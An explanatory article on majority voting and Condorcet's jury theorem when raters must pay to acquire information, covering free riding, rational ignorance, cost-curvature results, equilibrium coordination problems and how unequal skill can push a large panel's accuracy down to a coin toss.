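# Aggregating the judgements of raters with unequal skill and costly effort

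## The problem: one right answer, many raters, and effort that costs something

Groups often settle questions of fact by voting. Suppose that 101 engineers must say which of two load calculations for a bridge is correct. Each can spend an hour checking the calculations or just guess. The answer with more votes becomes the group's answer, and all the engineers benefit if it is correct. How often will the group be right? Mathematicians, economists and political scientists have studied this question since the eighteenth century, with juries, committees and electorates in mind. It also applies to the annotators who label data for AI models. Below, *rater* means any of these people, and a *panel* is the set of raters whose votes count.

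The bridge is a common-value decision, meaning that the raters would all agree on the better option if they knew the facts. Which option is better is therefore a matter of fact, and the vote can get it right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the existence of such a fact, fixed independently of how the group decides, as the field's central commitment. A vote on what colour to paint the bridge is different, because two people can know everything about the paint and still disagree without either being mistaken, so the vote can only balance their tastes.

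### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking many people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions. Suppose that raters vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Then the chance that the majority of an odd-sized panel is right rises with the panel's size and approaches one. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, a panel of three is right 65 percent of the time, a panel of 11 about 75 percent, and a panel of 101 about 98 percent. Paroush (1998) points out in *Stay away from fair coins* that Condorcet never stated this theorem explicitly; Duncan Black put it together in 1958 from the hypothetical cases in the essay.

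Critics of the theorem have focused mostly on independence, one of its three premises. Doctors who run separate tests on one patient seem independent, but if something in the patient's physiology upsets every test, even a thousand tests will repeat the same error. The models below assume independence, so their results are best cases in this respect.

Anyone who relies on the Condorcet jury theorem also needs positive evidence that the voters' accuracy is above one half. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) draws each voter's accuracy at random from a distribution centred on one half, as someone with no evidence about the voters' competence either way might do. The majority's chance of being right then almost surely fails to tend to one as the number of voters grows.

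The premise that matters most here is that each rater's accuracy is fixed. A rater who is right 60 percent of the time on a panel of three is assumed to be just as accurate on a panel of 333. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the doubtful assumptions, because members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and try less hard. Each of the engineers is 60 percent accurate only if she spends an hour on the question, and whether she does depends on what she expects the hour to achieve.

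### A model with costly effort

*Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (Martinelli, 2003) models voters who choose their own accuracy and bear its cost. *Costly information acquisition. Part I* (Triossi, 2008) lets that cost differ between voters. The common form of the model is as follows.

There are two equally likely states of the world. Option A is better in one and option B in the other. The panel has an odd number of raters, N = 2n + 1, so the vote cannot tie. Each rater chooses a signal quality x between 0 and 1/2, then privately receives a signal that points to the better option with probability 1/2 + x. A signal of quality 0 is no better than a coin toss, and one of quality 1/2 is always right. Everyone then votes, and the simple majority decides. Each rater receives the stake r if the group is right and nothing if it is wrong, regardless of how they voted.

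Quality x costs a rater C(x, α), where α is the rater's skill type. The most skilled raters have α = 0, and a higher α makes learning more costly. Making no effort costs nothing, and each further unit of quality costs more than the last. The marginal cost C_x is the rate at which cost rises with quality. For the most skilled type, marginal cost starts at zero, C_x(0, 0) = 0, so the first small amount of quality costs almost nothing. The cost curvature c = C_xx(0, 0) measures how quickly marginal cost rises from zero.

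The assumption about the first bit of information matters because, if even the most skilled rater had to make a definite effort to get it, nobody on a large enough panel would gather any. Martinelli defends the assumption by reading C as the cost of paying a little attention to news that reaches people anyway. That is plausible for an electorate but less obvious for the engineers, who have to open the file before they learn anything.

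Most of the later analysis relies on the average quality x̄, which is the expected signal quality of a rater drawn at random from the panel, counting those who make no effort as zero. If 2 percent of raters know the answer for certain and the rest guess, x̄ is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. As long as the guessers split evenly between the options, a randomly drawn rater votes correctly with probability 1/2 + x̄.

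The model can also allow for differences in taste. In Martinelli's version, a fraction ε of voters wants A and an equal fraction wants B, whatever the facts. Their votes cancel on average, and x̄ is multiplied by 1 − 2ε because only the remaining voters respond to information.

### The chance that one vote decides

A rater's vote changes the outcome only when the other 2n raters split evenly, n on each side. The probability of that event is the pivotal probability, p. Any particular pattern of n correct and n wrong votes has probability (1/2 + x̄)ⁿ(1/2 − x̄)ⁿ, and there are (2n)!/(n!n!) such patterns, so

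p = [(2n)!/(n!n!)] × (1/4 − x̄²)ⁿ.

When the votes are close to even, x̄ is close to zero and the last factor is close to 1/4ⁿ. Stirling's approximation for factorials then gives

p ≈ 1/√(πn).

A rater's chance of deciding the outcome falls more slowly than the panel grows. If everyone else tosses a coin, the chance is about 8 in 100 on a panel of 101 and about 8 in 1,000 on a panel of 10,001, so making the panel about 100 times larger cuts the chance by a factor of about ten.

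The probability p falls much further when the other raters are competent. If the other members of the panel of 101 are each right 60 percent of the time, p drops from 8 percent to about 1 percent. On a panel of 1,001 such people, it is about one in 29 billion, because a large group of accurate voters almost never splits evenly. A rater whose colleagues are well informed therefore has a reason not to gather information.

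What does a rater gain from better information? The chance that the group is right consists of a part that her vote cannot affect, plus p × (1/2 + x). One more unit of quality raises that chance by p, which is worth p × r to her. She therefore buys quality up to the point where

p × r = C_x(x, α),

and she buys none if her marginal cost already exceeds p × r at zero effort. But every other rater also receives r when the group is right. The same unit of quality is worth N × p × r to the panel as a whole, N times what it is worth to the person who pays for it.

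Suppose an hour's check raises an engineer's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent, and each engineer would give up 20 hours for the group to be right rather than wrong. An engineer deciding alone would gain 0.1 × 20 = 2 hours' worth from checking, so she would check. On the panel of 101, if the others guess, she gains only 0.1 × 0.08 × 20 = 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes, while the panel as a whole gains 16 hours. If the others have all checked, she gains about 75 seconds and the panel about two hours. Either way, checking is worth less than an hour to her but more than an hour to the panel. If all 101 checked, they would spend 101 hours and gain about 970. If they all follow their own interest, nobody checks, and the panel is right half the time, whereas a single engineer would check and be right 60 percent of the time.

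Economists call this free riding. Everyone benefits no matter who does the work, so each person leaves it to others. The engineers' case is more extreme than the general model because their check is all or nothing. In the general model, a rater can choose any x and may still find a quick glance worthwhile.

There is also always a stable pattern in which nobody looks. If everyone votes for A without looking, no single vote can change the result, so p is zero and nobody has a reason to look. The interesting cases are informative equilibria, stable patterns of behaviour in which at least some raters make the effort to get information.

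All this assumes that raters vote sincerely, meaning for the option their own signal favours. A strategic rater instead votes as if her vote were decisive, since it makes no difference otherwise. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere and strategic votes can differ even among people who all want the right answer. Suppose there are nine raters, each with a 90 percent chance of seeing a signal for A when A is better, but only a 60 percent chance of seeing a signal for B when B is better. A rater who sees a signal for A has reason to think A is better. But if the others vote sincerely, her vote counts only when they split four to four, and that split is about fifty times likelier when B is better. Her own signal reduces the odds to about 22 to 1, still in favour of B, so she should vote against her signal.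 In the symmetric model, where the states are equally likely and signals are equally accurate in both, an even split among the others favours neither option, so a rater who has made the effort to get a signal does best to follow it.

### Rational ignorance

The free-rider problem in voting predates these models. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) argued that becoming informed is not worth even a trivial effort in a large electorate, because one vote is so unlikely to be decisive. Political ignorance is then a sensible response to the voter's situation rather than a sign of apathy. Downs called becoming informed "collectively rational, but individually irrational" because most citizens would be better off if all were informed, but each benefits from an informed electorate whether or not he has contributed to it.

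Downs allowed for two exceptions: some information is free, such as what people hear on the car radio or read in the newspaper at the barber's, and some people simply enjoy being informed. The second exception could matter a good deal, because a rater who takes pride in being right gets the full benefit of each unit of quality, without the discount p. On a panel of 10,001, p is at most about 0.008 if the others vote independently with even odds or better of being right. A personal satisfaction worth one hundredth of the stake would then be a stronger motive than the decision itself. The basic model leaves such motives out.

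Martinelli distinguished two forms of the claim called rational ignorance. The weak form is that each voter sees that one vote hardly matters and so learns little or nothing. The strong form is that an election is no more likely than a fair coin toss to produce the outcome that serves the majority. Downs supports the weak form in his article, but about outcomes he claims only that democracies run at less than their maximum efficiency, which is a much weaker claim than the strong form.

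The strong form does not follow from the weak one, because the majority's accuracy depends on both how much each rater has learned and how many raters there are. If each of 10,001 raters has learned only enough to be right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right nearly 98 percent of the time. If each is right 50.1 percent of the time, the majority is right only 58 percent of the time.

### How fast quality can fall before the majority fails

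Aggregation is *full* if the chance of a correct decision tends to one as the panel grows and its members' effort shrinks. It is *partial* if that chance tends to a value between one half and one, and *failed* if it tends to one half. Which of these happens depends on how large the correct option's average lead is relative to the random scatter of the votes.

With N raters, each right with probability 1/2 + x̄, the expected number of correct votes is N/2 + N·x̄, so the correct side leads the halfway mark by N·x̄ votes. The variance of the count is N(1/4 − x̄²), which is close to N/4 when x̄ is small, and so the standard deviation is about √N/2. Divide the lead by the standard deviation and the result is 2√N·x̄. The number of correct votes is approximately normal, so the majority is right with probability close to

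Φ(2√N·x̄),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the 101 engineers with x̄ = 0.1, 2√N·x̄ is about 2.01 and Φ is 0.978, in line with the 98 percent above.

The textbook central limit theorem does not directly apply here, because it assumes a fixed distribution and each rater's accuracy changes as the panel grows. Martinelli instead used the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of the normal approximation for a panel of any size N. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Triossi extended the argument to raters of unequal skill, with x̄ in place of a common quality. Both write the limit as Φ(2√2·√n·x̄), which is equivalent to Φ(2√N·x̄) because N is about 2n.

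How often the majority is right therefore depends on whether √N·x̄ grows, levels off or falls to zero as raters are added. The table compares three panels that all start with 101 raters and an average quality of 0.05, but whose average quality declines at different speeds as they grow.

| Average quality falls in proportion to | Majority right, N = 101 | N = 10,001 | N = 1,000,001 | Aggregation |
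|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N^(1/4) | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | full |
| 1/√N | 84% | 84% | 84% | partial |
| 1/N | 84% | 54% | 50.4% | failed |

In every row, the average rater is more accurate than a coin flip at every panel size. Aggregation still fails in the last row because each new rater adds nearly as much noise as any other voter and hardly any information. This happens whenever x̄ falls faster than 1/√N.

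The same threshold appears without any theory of effort. In *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, Berend and Paroush (1998) considered independent voters with arbitrary, unequal accuracies. Provided that some positive share of the voters is neither almost infallible nor almost always wrong, the majority's chance of being right tends to 1 exactly when (average accuracy − 1/2) × √N grows without limit, where N is the number of voters. In one of their examples, the accuracy of the i-th voter, beyond the first few, is 1/2 + 1/i^h. With h = 1/3, the thousandth voter is right 60 percent of the time and the millionth 51 percent, and the majority's chance of being right still tends to 1. With h = 1, the thousandth voter is right 50.1 percent of the time, the condition fails, and the majority's chance of being right falls towards 1/2, even though every voter is right more than half the time.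 Paroush had warned of this possibility and concluded that people whose judgement is close to a coin toss add noise and have no essential part in the decision.

In the model with costly effort, the raters' own choices determine how fast average quality falls as N grows. Their incentive to learn, p × r, falls at least as fast as 1/√N, which is the threshold rate. If average quality shrinks in proportion to the incentive, the panel can end up exactly at the threshold, and if it shrinks faster, the majority fails. Martinelli found conditions under which equally skilled raters stay at or above the threshold, but Triossi (2013), in *Costly information acquisition. Is it better to toss a coin?*, proved that unequal skill can push a panel below it.

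## Raters of equal skill: when many small efforts add up

Martinelli found that when raters are equally skilled and all face the same cost function C(x), the accuracy of a large panel depends on the shape of that function very close to zero.

### How effort responds to the incentive

If every rater chooses the same quality x, the condition p × r = C′(x) becomes

[(2n)!/(n!n!)] × (1/4 − x²)ⁿ × r = C′(x).

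As x rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they can meet only once. There is therefore at most one pattern in which all raters make the same positive effort. If C′(0) = 0, the two sides meet at every panel size. But as raters join, the left side shrinks to zero at any given x, so the effort at which the sides meet also shrinks to zero, which is the weak form of rational ignorance.

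If C′(0) is positive, raters stop making any effort once the panel reaches some finite size. Suppose that C′(0) is a tenth of the stake, so that the first percentage point of accuracy costs about a thousandth of the stake. A rater deciding alone would gain ten times that amount from it. On a panel of 65, her vote decides the outcome at most 9.9 percent of the time, so she would gain slightly less from that point than it costs. All members therefore guess on panels of 65 or more. If C′(0) were ten times smaller, this threshold would rise about a hundredfold, to 6,367 raters.

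At the other extreme, raters may pick up a little information without effort. Each is then right slightly more than half the time, however large the panel is, so Condorcet's theorem applies even if no one makes an effort.

### Three cases when the first bit of information is almost free

Martinelli proved that when C′(0) = 0, how well judgements aggregate depends on the cost curvature c = C″(0). Aggregation is full if c is zero and partial if c is positive and finite, and it fails if c is infinite.

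The middle case has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive. For small x, marginal cost is about c·x, and the chance of an even split is about e^(−4nx²)/√(πn). Let k = 2√N·x, so that the majority is right with probability Φ(k). Since N is about 2n, the exponent 4nx² equals k²/2 and x equals k/(2√(2n)). The condition for the best effort becomes

r × e^(−k²/2)/√(πn) = c × k/(2√(2n)).

The factor √n cancels because the incentive and the quality it buys both fall as 1/√N. Writing φ(k) = e^(−k²/2)/√(2π) for the standard normal density leaves

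k/φ(k) = 4r/c.

The left side rises with k, so a higher stake or a flatter cost curve makes a large panel more accurate. With r = 1 and C(x) = x², the curvature is 2 and the equation gives k ≈ 0.647, so the limiting accuracy is Φ(0.647) ≈ 0.741. With a stake ten times larger, it is 96 percent. Accuracy is lower if some raters vote for a favourite regardless of the facts, because the right side is then multiplied by the share of raters who respond to facts. If a fifth of the panel always votes for A and another fifth always votes for B, the limiting accuracy at r = 1 falls from 74 to 67 percent.

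The other two cases follow from the same equation. If c is zero, √N·x grows without limit as the panel grows, and the majority's accuracy tends to one. This is because, if √N·x settled at a finite value, every rater would want to learn more: with both sides of the condition multiplied by √n, the incentive side would approach a positive number while the cost side approached zero. If c is infinite, the cost side outgrows the incentive side at any positive value of √N·x, so √N·x must fall to zero.

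Power functions C(x) = x^γ cover all three cases. Their second derivative at zero is infinite for γ between 1 and 2, equal to 2 for γ = 2, and zero for γ above 2. The table uses r = 1.

| Cost function | One rater alone | N = 101 | N = 1,001 | Unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^1.5 | 94% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| x² | 100% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.1% |
| x³ | 100% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 100% |

When the cost is x^1.5, marginal cost is proportional to the square root of x, so quality is proportional to the square of the incentive. Halving the incentive cuts quality to a quarter. Quality then falls as 1/N, too fast for additional raters to make up for it.

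With cubic cost, quality is proportional to the square root of the incentive, so halving the incentive cuts quality by only 29 percent. In equilibrium, x falls only a little more slowly than 1/√N. If it fell as slowly as 1/N^(1/4), the panel would be so accurate that it would almost never split evenly, and its members would lose their reason to look. The panel therefore improves slowly, and ten times as many raters cut the error rate from 4.7 percent to 2.0 percent.

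Votes in such panels are close. On the cubic panel of 1,001, each rater is right 53.2 percent of the time, so the expected split is about 53 to 47. Yet the majority picks the better option 98 percent of the time. Martinelli proved that the winning margin, as a share of the votes, tends to zero as the panel grows whenever C′(0) = 0. A narrow result on a large panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel was badly informed.

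These results rely on raters responding to very small incentives. With quadratic cost, r/c = 0.25 and a panel of 10,001, the equilibrium effort makes each rater right 50.19 percent of the time and costs her about seven millionths of the stake. If everyone treated so small a benefit as zero, the panel's accuracy would drop from 64.5 percent to 50 percent. Martinelli acknowledged that such a slight departure from rationality would do a lot of damage, but added that people may just as well overestimate how much their own vote matters.

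### One rater deciding alone

In the table, one rater also does better than a large panel in two of the three cases and at least as well in the third. Someone who decides alone is always pivotal, so p = 1 and she learns until r = C′(x). With quadratic cost, C(x) = c·x²/2, she stops at x = r/c and is right with probability 1/2 + r/c, or with certainty once r/c reaches one half. For r/c = 0.25, her accuracy is 0.75. At the same ratio, the unlimited panel has k/φ(k) = 1, which gives k ≈ 0.372 and an accuracy of about 0.645.

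With quadratic cost, the lone rater is more accurate than the unlimited panel at every stake. The panel's advantage over a coin flip, Φ(k) − 1/2, is at most φ(0)·k, or about 0.40k. The lone rater's advantage is r/c = k/(4φ(k)), which is at least 0.63k, until she reaches certainty. Up to that point, the panel's advantage is at most 64 percent of hers. After it, she is always right, and the panel can still be wrong.

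The panel also spends less effort in total. At r/c = 0.25, a lone rater's effort costs her 12.5 percent of the stake, while the members of a very large panel together spend 6.9 percent of one rater's stake, however many they are. She would rather be on the panel, where she gets 64.5 percent of the stake at almost no cost, than decide alone and keep 62.5 percent. Everyone else would rather she decided alone, because they would get 75 percent without any effort.

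Free riding accounts for most of the panel's poor performance. If 1,001 raters with these costs could commit to the common level of effort that served them best, each would be right about 55 percent of the time, at a cost of half a percent of the stake, and the majority would be right 99.9 percent of the time. When raters choose their effort individually, each is right 50.6 percent of the time.

Cubic cost reverses the ranking because the total cost of reaching a given accuracy falls as more raters share the work. To reach accuracy Φ(k), each of N raters needs quality k/(2√N). With quadratic cost, each rater's cost is proportional to 1/N, so the total is the same for any large panel. With cubic cost, the total is proportional to 1/√N. Free riding still holds effort down, but the fall in total cost eventually outweighs it. With cost x^1.5, the total rises with N, so dividing the work is wasteful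 even if no one shirks.

When the cost of effort is cubic and r = 1, a lone rater is already certain to be right, so a panel can at best match her. At a stake of 0.1875, she is right 75 percent of the time. A majority vote of three raters is slightly less accurate, at 74 percent, but accuracy rises to 86 percent with 101 raters, 93 percent with 1,001 and 97 percent with 10,001. In general, when c = 0, a majority vote of a large enough panel is more accurate than any lone rater who would stop short of certainty.

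The answer is similar when evidence has normally distributed noise. Kitahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Majority rule or delegation?*, showed that the shape of the marginal cost function then determines whether a large electorate or a single delegate does better. According to their earlier *Condorcet Jury Theorem or Rational Ignorance* (2005), the delegate does better if marginal cost rises at a steady or slowing rate, while the electorate does better if it rises at an increasing rate and the stake is high enough.

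Using a related model in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Koriyama and Szentes (2009) found that the best panel size is finite.

### Richer evidence and unequal effort

Martinelli assumes that each rater sees one of two signals and that all raters make the same effort. Neither assumption matters much as long as the two options are treated alike.

Kitahara and Sekiguchi allowed any kind of signal that is symmetric between the options, such as a number, a long report or a noisy measurement. A rater can use the signal only to vote, so all that matters is how often her vote is right and how much effort that accuracy takes. Any such signal therefore reduces to Martinelli's two signals.

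They also showed that if the cost of accuracy has positive curvature, all raters on a large panel choose the same accuracy, so a few cannot make most of the effort while the rest make little. Suppose two raters chose different accuracies. The difference between their marginal costs, divided by the difference between their accuracies, would have to equal the difference between two probabilities of a near-even split among the others. On a large panel both probabilities are close to zero, but positive curvature keeps the ratio away from zero, so the two accuracies cannot differ. When the curvature is zero, unequal effort is possible, but the majority's accuracy still tends to one. These results cover only equilibria in which each rater treats the two options symmetrically.

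Chen (2021), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition*, appears to reach a different conclusion. Each rater observes the truth plus a normally distributed error and incurs a cost for precision, which is one divided by the error's variance. Chen found that a large panel's accuracy tends to one if the marginal cost of precision starts at zero, and to less than one if it starts above zero. Martinelli also required the second derivative of the cost to be zero, and Chen attributed the difference to the coarseness of Martinelli's two-valued signal.

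The two conditions agree once they are expressed in the same units. A rater with precision q is right with probability Φ(√q/2), so for small q, q is about 8πx², where x is signal quality, the amount by which that probability exceeds one half. A constant marginal cost of precision is therefore a quadratic cost of accuracy, which is Martinelli's middle case, and a marginal cost that starts at zero corresponds to c = 0. Chen also stated that nobody on a large panel acquires any precision if its marginal cost starts above zero. That is hard to reconcile with Chen's formula, in which the marginal value of precision is unlimited at zero, and with the converted model, in which effort shrinks as the panel grows but never reaches zero.

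Chen's main model allows a more useful comparison because its raters report numbers rather than votes. They scale their reports to their precision and the group acts on the average, so no information is lost. If each added unit of precision takes the same effort, the panel's total precision is the same at every size. If one rater alone would be right 75 percent of the time, a panel of ten or ten thousand would be too.

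If the same raters cast yes-or-no votes, a panel of unlimited size reaches an accuracy of 68 percent, according to Martinelli's formula after converting their effort costs. A vote discards the strength of the evidence behind it, and on a large panel this lowers accuracy as much as cutting the stake by 36 percent would. Asking for numbers avoids that loss, but if each unit of precision takes the same effort, a large panel still has no advantage over one person.

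### When raters start out leaning one way

So far we have assumed that raters with no information are exactly indifferent between A and B. Usually they favour one, for example because one load calculation comes from the more reliable firm or because one kind of error is worse than the other.

Chen worked through an example in which raters favour one option by about 11 to 1 before they learn anything. On panels of up to eight, nobody acquires information. At nine members everybody does, and effort per person then rises with panel size up to about 13 members before declining as usual. A weak signal has no value to a nearly convinced group because it cannot change the decision. It becomes valuable when other members' information has brought the group close to changing its mind. One rater's effort can therefore encourage another's, which is the reverse of free riding.

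Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, found that this has serious consequences for majority voting. The model is Martinelli's, except that A is the better bet for an uninformed rater. In any informative equilibrium on a large panel, each rater votes for A without looking with some probability δ, and otherwise buys quality x and follows the signal. A's expected share of the vote is

1/2 + δ/2 + (1 − δ)x when A is better, and
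1/2 + δ/2 − (1 − δ)x when B is better.

When B is the right choice, its expected vote share is above half only if (1 − δ)x is greater than δ/2, so that informed votes outweigh the blind votes for A.

Raters will mix the two kinds of behaviour only if both serve them equally well. Blind votes for A make this possible. They push the count towards A, so an even split is more likely when B is better. A rater who considers what her vote would do in a tie therefore has a reason to lean towards B, and in equilibrium this reason just cancels her initial lean towards A. On large panels, for cost functions that are well behaved near zero, the condition is approximately

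8n·δ·x = ln(initial odds in favour of A),

where the odds take account of the stakes on each side. The condition fixes only the product of δ and x. A few blind voters and a lot of effort can satisfy it, and so can many blind voters and little effort.

More effort by others can strengthen or weaken a rater's reason to learn, depending on which option is ahead. If nobody votes blindly, more effort by others widens the winning margin in both states, so ties become rarer and each rater has less reason to learn. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. If there are so many blind votes that A leads even when B is better, more effort by others narrows A's lead in that state. A tie becomes more likely there, which gives each rater more reason to learn and can make efforts strategic complements. But the extra effort also widens A's lead when A is better, making a tie less likely in that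 state, so complementarity appears only over part of the range of x and only when δ is large enough.

Heese proved that, if C′(0) = C″(0) = 0 and raters are not exactly indifferent at the start, a large panel has exactly two kinds of informative equilibrium. In one, the chance of a correct decision tends to one as the panel grows, as Martinelli found. In the other, raters still acquire information, but the chance that A wins tends to one whether A is better or not. This second kind exists even when acquiring a little information takes almost no effort, as with C(x) = e^(−1/x), which vanishes faster than any power of x as x approaches zero.

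The problem also arises on small panels. One of Heese's examples has 21 voters, C(x) = x^2.3, a stake of 1 and a three-in-four chance that A is better. Solving the two equilibrium conditions numerically gives the following results.

| | High-effort equilibrium | Low-effort equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Raters voting for A without looking | 14% | 33% |
| Accuracy of the signals that the others buy | 59% | 55% |
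| Panel right when A is better | 92% | 97% |
| Panel right when B is better | 52% | 11% |
| Panel right overall | 82% | 76% |

Choosing A without any vote would be right 75 percent of the time, so the low-effort panel adds about one percentage point. Even the high-effort panel is right little more than half the time when B is the right answer. One rater deciding alone would find out the answer for certain, because the effort would reduce her payoff by 0.20 to 0.80, which is still more than the 0.75 she could expect from choosing A without checking.

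An earlier draft, *The Equilibrium Coordination Problem in Elections with Costly Information* (Heese, 2022), explained why the low-effort pattern persists. Votes cast without looking give A a comfortable expected lead, so a single vote is unlikely to be decisive and few raters think it worthwhile to look. A rater who tried harder alone would gain nothing. Many raters would have to start trying harder together, each expecting the others to do the same.

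Martinelli's theorem still holds, but only as a statement about what is possible. When c = 0, a large panel of equally skilled raters can get the answer right almost always, but whether it does depends on which equilibrium its members settle into. The abstract of Martinelli's published article already uses this narrower wording ("there is a sequence of equilibria"), though Heese notes that one of the theorems can also be read as a claim about every informative equilibrium, and that claim is false. The basic model has no bad equilibrium, because equally likely states and equal stakes put it exactly at the point of indifference. This is why Kitahara and Sekiguchi could find a single limit where Heese found two.

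Heese interprets the two equilibria as different cultures of being informed. In some societies people expect one another to follow the news, and in others they expect to hear important news without seeking it out. This might explain why a large meta-analysis of voter-information campaigns found little effect. A campaign that makes facts easier to get does not move people out of the low-effort equilibrium if they still expect everyone else to stay uninformed. Simpler explanations also fit, such as voters ignoring or distrusting the leaflets. Heese leaves the question of how often real groups get stuck in this way to future experiments.

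## Raters of unequal skill: why the majority can be no better than a coin

The 101 engineers are unlikely to be equally good at checking load calculations. A bridge designer may spot an error in minutes, while a software engineer may need a week to understand what the numbers mean. Triossi (2009), in *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin?*, let the cost of learning differ from rater to rater and found that a large panel can then do no better than a coin, even with costs at which a panel of equally skilled raters would be right well over half the time.

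The model was meant to fit three facts about electorates. The average voter knows little about policy, only a small fraction of voters are informed at all, and educated citizens know more than others. A panel of equally skilled raters who all make the same small effort fits only the first fact.

Each rater has a skill type α between 0 and 1, where 0 is the most skilled. Types are drawn independently from the same distribution, and each rater knows her own type when she chooses her effort. The density of types at zero, f(0), is positive, so a large panel includes some raters with nearly the highest possible skill. The other assumptions are as before.

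### Fewer raters look, and those who do learn less

Two numbers describe marginal cost near zero. The curvature c measures how fast it rises with quality. The other number, d = C_xα(0, 0), measures how fast the cost of the first bit of information rises as skill declines. For small x and α,

C_x(x, α) ≈ c·x + d·α.

A rater looks only if the first bit of information costs less than it is worth to her, so d·α must be below p·r. The cutoff type is therefore p·r/d. Raters below the cutoff learn until marginal cost equals p·r, which gives them quality

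x(α) = (p·r − d·α)/c.

On a graph of quality against type, this is a straight line that starts at p·r/c for the most skilled rater and reaches zero at the cutoff. The area under it is a triangle with base p·r/d and height p·r/c. Multiplying that area by the density of types gives the average quality of the whole panel:

x̄ ≈ f(0) × (p·r)²/(2·c·d).

If the chance p of casting the deciding vote halves, half as many raters look and those who do learn half as much on average, so average quality x̄ falls to a quarter of its previous value. Since p falls at least as fast as 1/√N, x̄ falls at least as fast as 1/N, which is much faster than the threshold rate of 1/√N.

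By the same formula, the correct option's expected lead on a large panel, N·x̄, cannot exceed about f(0)·r²/(π·c·d) votes, however many raters join. The random scatter of the votes grows in proportion to √N, so it eventually becomes much larger than the lead.

Suppose, for example, that C(x, α) = 2x² + αx, the stake is 1 and types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Marginal cost is 4x + α, so c = 4, d = 1 and x̄ = p²/8. A randomly chosen rater deciding alone has p = 1 and an expected quality of 1/8, and so is right 62.5 percent of the time. With three raters, p = 1/2 − 2x̄², and solving the two equations gives x̄ ≈ 0.031. The majority is then right 54.6 percent of the time.

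| Panel size | Share who look | Average accuracy of those who look | Correct side's expected lead over the halfway mark, in votes | Standard deviation, in votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62.5% | 0.13 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 56.2% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 54.6% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 51.0% | 0.08 | 5.0 | 50.6% |
| 1,001 | 2.5% | 50.3% | 0.08 | 15.8 | 50.2% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 50.1% | 0.08 | 50.0 | 50.06% |

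About eight of the 101 raters on the smaller panel look, and about 80 of the 10,001 on the larger one do. But each of the 80 learns only a tenth as much as each of the eight, so the expected lead is about a twelfth of a vote on both panels.

The most skilled raters in this example have the cost function 2x², the same as in the previous section's equal-skill case with r/c = 0.25. A large panel of only these raters would be right 64.5 percent of the time. When the panel is drawn from a pool that also includes less skilled people, its majority is no better than a coin.

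These raters have the skill to decide well but too little reason to use it, so they put in very little effort. A lone rater spends 8.3 percent of the stake on average, while the panel of 101 together spends about 0.4 percent of one rater's stake. If they could commit to the pattern of effort that served them best, the panel of 101 would be right 98 percent of the time, at an average cost of 6 percent of the stake per rater. A panel of 10,001 would be right 99.9 percent of the time for 0.4 percent each. Triossi proved more generally that there is always a common strategy under which accuracy approaches one and the cost per rater approaches zero as the panel grows.

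### Why one kind of adjustment is survivable

When raters are equally skilled, all of them still look, and only their quality shrinks. On the graph, the triangle becomes a rectangle of fixed width whose height is proportional to p. Average quality is therefore proportional to p rather than p², which is just enough for partial aggregation.

Martinelli (2007), in *Rational ignorance and voting behavior*, studied voters who face different costs of information and can either buy information of a single fixed quality or go without. The fraction who buy approaches zero as the electorate grows, but some voters still buy information in arbitrarily large electorates if the lowest possible cost is zero. Everyone is better off than in any equilibrium without information, although voters generally buy too little.

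The reason is again visible on the graph. Let q be the fixed quality, and suppose the density of raters whose cost is close to zero is g. A rater buys if the cost is below p·r·q, so a share g·p·r·q of the panel buys, and

x̄ ≈ g·r·q²·p.

The rectangle's height is now fixed and its width is proportional to p, so average quality is again proportional to p. By the same steps as in the equal-skill case, the majority's accuracy tends to Φ(k), where k/φ(k) = 4·g·r·q².

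Suppose a single check settles the question for certain, so that q = 1/2, and that its cost is spread evenly across raters from zero to the full stake. Then x̄ = p/4, the same as for the panel of equally skilled raters with cost 2x². The two panels are equally accurate at every size, although knowledge is distributed very differently within them.

| Panel size | Equal skill, adjustable quality | Unequal cost, one fixed quality | Unequal skill, adjustable quality |
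|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 67.4% | 54.6% |
| 101 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50.6% |
| 10,001 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 50.06% |

On the equally skilled panel of 10,001, each rater is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. On the panel with the single check, about 37 people know the answer and the rest guess. In both cases, the correct option is expected to get about 19 votes more than half, with a standard deviation of 50 votes. When raters differ in skill and can adjust their quality, the expected lead is 0.08 votes.

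The form of a task can therefore matter as much as who does it. If the engineers can only run a standard test or skip it, those who run it remain fully reliable however large the panel becomes. If they can also skim the file, those who look at it will read it less carefully as the panel grows.

### Triossi's theorem

The general result covers any smooth cost function with C_x(0, 0) = 0 for which at least one of C_xx(0, 0) and C_xα(0, 0) is positive. Costs must rise with quality and type, as must marginal costs, and all raters of the same type must follow the same strategy. The theorem has two parts:

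- If the expected stakes in the two states are equal, informative equilibria exist on large panels, and in every sequence of them the chance of a correct decision tends to one half.
- If the expected stakes are unequal, no informative equilibrium exists once the panel is large enough.

The expected stake in a state is the probability of that state multiplied by the value of a correct decision there. Two states have equal expected stakes if they are equally likely and a correct decision is worth the same in each, or if one is rarer but a correct decision is worth proportionately more there.

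Aggregation fails even if only one of the two derivatives is positive, although it fails more slowly. Triossi checked the case where marginal cost is initially flat in quality but rises steadily with type, and the reverse case.

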